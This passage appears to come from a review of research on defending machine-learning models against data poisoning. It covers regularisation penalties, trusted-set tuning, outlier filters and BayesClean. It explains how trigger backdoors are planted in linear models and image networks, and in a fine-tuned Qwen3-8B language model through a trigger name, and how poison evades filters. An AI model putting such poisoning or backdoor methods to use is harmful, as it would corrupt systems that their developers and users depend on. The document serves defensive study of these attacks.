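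The score for λ_RMD generally fell between those for no penalty and a large fixed penalty. This is unsurprising, since the learner chose λ to minimise the loss on the trusted set, not to keep the same features. An engineer who uses the weights to decide which sensors to keep might therefore want a stronger penalty than one who only needs accurate predictions. For images, a low score can also exaggerate the change. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so switching from one to the other reduces the overlap even though the model's predictions may hardly change.

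## Assumptions behind the result and evidence from other kinds of poisoning

In the Imperial experiments, the learner chooses λ to minimise its loss on the trusted set. Retuning λ can therefore counter only attacks that raise this loss, and some attacks leave it unchanged.

### A clean and representative trusted set

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume that the trusted points are clean and representative of the data the model will be used on. They acknowledge in a footnote that poor trusted data can limit the model's performance. They drew the training, trusted and test images at random from one pool, so their experiments could not measure the size of this effect.

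A factory's trusted set is unlikely to be such a fair sample, since the engineer may check only the sensors that are easiest to reach. In the one-weight model from the start of this account, honest sensors report y = x and the right weight is 1. If the hand-checked sensors all read 20% low, the learner will choose e^λ = 0.25 on clean training data and get w = 0.8, a 20% error without any attack. If they read 20% high, a learner trained with the false reading that raised w to 1.24 will get w = 1.2, which removes only a sixth of the error the attack caused.

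An attacker with access to the trusted set could cause such errors deliberately. But because the learner tunes only a single λ, the attacker could only push it towards a penalty that is too weak or too strong.

### Why cross-validation is a poor substitute

Cross-validation needs no trusted data, but on a poisoned dataset the poison affects the scores too.

Suppose 20 of 100 sensors are malicious and report y = 3x, while the rest report y = x. Without a penalty, training finds w = 1.4. If every part of the data contains the same share of poison, w = 1.4 also gets the best score, with an average squared error of 0.64 against 0.80 for the correct weight of 1. Cross-validation therefore selects no penalty. With a few clean readings, the learner would choose e^λ = 0.4, which restores w = 1.

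Cross-validation gives some protection when the poison is too rare to appear in every part of the data. With one false reading of 25 among 100 readings, five-fold cross-validation would choose a penalty of about 0.05 and lower the weight from 1.24 to 1.18. The attacks in the journal article corrupt up to 35% of the training data, so nearly every part would contain plenty of poison.

### Full knowledge and an imperfect search

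Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that they must assume an attacker with full knowledge to study the worst case. A defence that holds against such an attacker should also hold against one who knows less.

That reasoning holds only if the search finds the strongest attack, and a local search may miss it, as the example with ten readings showed. An attacker with the same knowledge and a better search could do more harm, so the measured errors are a lower limit on the worst-case error. The researchers leave other ways of solving minimax problems to future work.

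A gradient search that takes a lot of computation may not be the best attack on a simple model. In *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021), Cinà and colleagues found that a much faster heuristic did about as much damage to linear classifiers as bilevel optimisation, and sometimes more. This doesn't prove that the Imperial attack is weak, but the journal article tests no other attack. One quick check would be to run several simple attacks against a learner who retunes λ and report the worst result.

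### Two classes and small models

Every task in the experiments has only two classes, and the neural networks are small. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reply that optimal attacks on neural networks take far more computation than attacks on linear models, and that most earlier studies had not gone beyond linear classifiers.

This is a good reason for starting small, but the researchers also conclude that regularisation matters more in complex models. They compared logistic regression with two small network designs, which is weak evidence for a trend. With ten classes, the attacker could also choose which wrong label to give each point, and the learner's single λ would have to limit many more kinds of error.

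The same method would not scale to a large model, because storing 800 training steps for one with eight billion parameters would take about 26 terabytes.

### Attacks that clean data cannot reveal

The loss on a trusted set measures average performance, so an attack on one machine's readings barely changes it if few of the trusted readings come from that machine. A backdoor can be even harder to notice, because clean inputs do not contain the trigger. The Imperial group left targeted attacks to future work.

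Granziol and Flynn's (2025) results in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* suggest how little a trusted set might reveal. They marked 10% of the handwritten digits other than 0 with a small cross as a trigger, relabelled them as 0, and trained a linear classifier. Its accuracy on clean digits was 87.75%, compared with 88.24% without the poison, a difference of two or three errors in a trusted set of 500 digits. The trigger worked on 79.8% of the digits that the clean and poisoned models had both classified correctly.

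A single poisoned point can be enough to plant a backdoor in a linear model trained with an L2 penalty. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* for an attacker who knows the strength of the penalty and some general facts about the data. If the point lies in a direction where clean data are always zero, such as a pixel that is always blank, the poisoned model makes exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as a model trained without the point.

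Retuning therefore cannot help in this case. At every penalty strength λ, the loss on the trusted set is the same with or without the poison, so the learner picks the same λ either way.

A stronger penalty makes the attack harder, because the poisoning point has to be larger. For a linear classifier attacked in an unused direction, the required size grows with the square root of the penalty's strength. A learner who used a much stronger penalty than the attacker expected might avoid the attack, but the trusted data would give them no reason to choose one. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a data check would detect the point, and their theorem for neural networks does not include a penalty.

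### When a stronger penalty helps the backdoor

Granziol and Flynn also studied how an L2 penalty affects a backdoor. They analysed ridge regression on random data in which an attacker adds a fixed signal to some examples and changes their labels. They derived a formula for how often the signal works as a trigger on new inputs. The success rate can both rise and fall as the penalty grows, but with about 1% of the data poisoned and as many features per example as in a standard set of handwritten digits, a stronger penalty tended to help the attacker.

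A penalty shrinks the weights, which weakens the model's response to the rest of the input as well as to the trigger. The trigger still works whenever its effect outweighs that of everything else.

Their formula shows this for a case with 1.3 features for every 100 examples, 1% poison and a signal three times the standard deviation of a feature. Raising the penalty's strength from 0 to 1 cuts the trigger's average push from 0.165 to 0.086 and the random variation in the model's output from 0.118 to 0.059. The success rate rises slightly, from 91.9% to 92.8%, where 50% would be chance.

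Granziol and Flynn saw a similar pattern in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 images. At ordinary learning rates and low levels of poison, the backdoor was less effective with weaker weight decay, the usual form of L2 regularisation in neural networks.

Granziol and Flynn studied a different threat from the one in the Imperial papers. They also tested a different defence, comparing fixed penalties without retuning them on trusted data. Their results do not contradict the finding on indiscriminate attacks, but they do mean that an engineer who strengthens the penalty against one kind of poisoning may make another kind slightly more effective.

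Penalising how sharply the loss changes with the input, as Granziol (2026) did in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, can work better than penalising the weights. In linear regression this amounts to a stronger L2 penalty, but in a neural network it has a different effect. The table gives his results for a network trained on CIFAR images with 2% of the data poisoned.

| Passes through the data | Penalty strength | Accuracy on clean images | Backdoor success |
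|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% |
| 90 | 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% |
| 90 | 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% |
| 450 | 10,000 | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 450 | 30,000 | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 450 | 100,000 | 79.05% | 70.68% |

After 90 passes, the strongest penalty had nearly eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy was almost six points lower than with the weakest. Training five times as long recovered about four of those points and raised the backdoor's success rate to 71%. This is evidence against Granziol's claim to have produced networks "immune to data poisoning".

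The table also shows why one could not simply tune this penalty with the Imperial method. The weakest penalty gives the highest accuracy on clean images, but the backdoor also works best there. A learner who tuned the penalty on clean trusted images would therefore probably choose the least protective value.

### Fine-tuned language models

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that clean data can strengthen a backdoor in a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list contained the trigger, the name Michael. The model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, with requests that contained a different name or no name, the model answered in German on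 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael.

They suggest that a penalty determines whether the model links the unwanted behaviour to the task or to the trigger. The two always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the data alone cannot determine which one goes with the behaviour. In a simple ridge-regression model, the penalty favours the task. Adding clean examples of the same task without the behaviour makes the trigger the better explanation, and the model learns the backdoor.

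The penalty is part of a possible explanation here, but the main experiments vary the mixture of data rather than the penalty's strength. Still, the finding that clean examples do not always dilute the poison matters to anyone who would rather add their trusted data to the training set than use it to tune λ.

None of the main experiments in these backdoor papers involves retuning a weight penalty on trusted data, and the Imperial group did not include language models in its experiments on regularisation. These experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether retuning would protect a large language model, even from an indiscriminate attack.

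### Penalties combined with outlier detection

Many defences try to find and remove suspicious points before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang reported in 2018 that optimised poison could get past such filters. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that some of their results for a linear classifier suggest that a stronger L2 penalty can make outlier detectors less effective.

The Imperial group reply that the results are not directly comparable because the threat model differs. Koh and colleagues' attacker has to get past a detector, while the attacker in the Imperial experiments faces no detector and can use any valid input. The reply is fair as far as error rates go, but an engineer might well want to use a penalty and a detector together. The journal article leaves that combination to future work.

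The same four researchers examined detection in their 2026 paper on regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues simulated attackers who do less damage so that their poisoned data looks more like genuine data. The researchers used datasets on loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household energy use, and poisoned up to 45% of the training points.

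They first tested three existing defences. TRIM repeatedly keeps the points that the model fits best, SEVER removes points with an unusual influence on training, and Huber regression limits the effect of large errors. Against poison that closely resembled clean data, most defences gave a higher error than using no defence. Even when the attacker cared only about damage, some defences helped only while the poison made up less than about 15% of the data.

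These comparisons are weaker evidence against the defences than they seem. Poison that resembles clean data does less harm, so the undefended model's error was lower and harder to improve on. The researchers also fixed the rejection rate, for defences that need one, at 40% of the training points, whatever the true share of poison. If 10% of the data is poisoned, at least three-quarters of the points such a defence discards are genuine.

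The paper does not test retuned regularisation either. The researchers tried choosing the penalty by cross-validation on clean data, got a very small value, and left the penalty out. Their earlier work had shown that a penalty chosen this way gives little protection under attack. They could naturally have added a model with a penalty retuned on trusted data, since DUTI, another defence in the later comparisons, already relies on a small trusted set.

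### BayesClean

The defence that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose instead, BayesClean, needs neither a trusted set nor an estimate of how much data is poisoned. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which produces a range of plausible weights instead of a single best set. The model has two hyperparameters. Call them a, which describes how tightly the weights should cluster around zero, and b, which describes how precise the training labels are. The average weights are

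w = (XᵀX + (a/b) I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the training inputs, y holds their labels and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression with an L2 penalty of strength a/b. BayesClean estimates a and b from the training data, poison included, by looking for the values that make the data most probable.

The model also gives a variance for each prediction:

variance = 1/b + xᵀ (b XᵀX + a I)⁻¹ x

The first term is the noise in the labels, and the second is the uncertainty about the weights. BayesClean takes the square root to get a standard deviation. It keeps training points within half a standard deviation of the prediction, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and rejects the rest. If the model predicts 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, it keeps readings from 19 to 21 and rejects those below 17 or above 23. The formula printed in the paper instead compares absolute values,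 so it would accept a reading of 0 in this example.

In the experiments, the researchers also discarded the flagged points. With bell-shaped noise and no attack, a band of half a standard deviation would keep only about 38% of the genuine points. Discarding points evenly on both sides of the prediction does not bias a linear model much, but it wastes data.

Poison that disagrees with the clean data raises the estimated noise, which widens the band. BayesClean therefore adjusts how much it rejects, whereas the other defences rejected a fixed quota. Those defences also tend to judge points by their errors. When there is a lot of poison, the model fits it, and the genuine points can have larger errors than the poisoned ones. In a simple simulated example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they made up about 24% of the data, even though the researchers had given it the exact number. BayesClean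 still filtered them out at 30%.

On the four real datasets, BayesClean performed about as well as the other defences against small amounts of damaging, easily detected poison. It did better than most of them once the poison exceeded roughly 20% to 30% of the data, including when the poison resembled clean data. DUTI also did well, except on the Boston house price dataset.

The researchers also used BayesClean to filter the training data of neural networks on the loan and heart-disease datasets. It was competitive in most cases, especially against large amounts of inconspicuous poison. But the networks often had a higher error with a defence than without one, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call for more research on protecting neural networks.

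BayesClean was tested against a less informed attacker than the retuned penalty was. The attacker in the regression paper knew the training data and the model but not the defence, and designed the poison for an unprotected model. In the earlier experiments, the attacker knew how the learner would choose λ and could plan for it. An attacker who knew about BayesClean could plan for it too, and the paper does not test how well the defence would work in that case.
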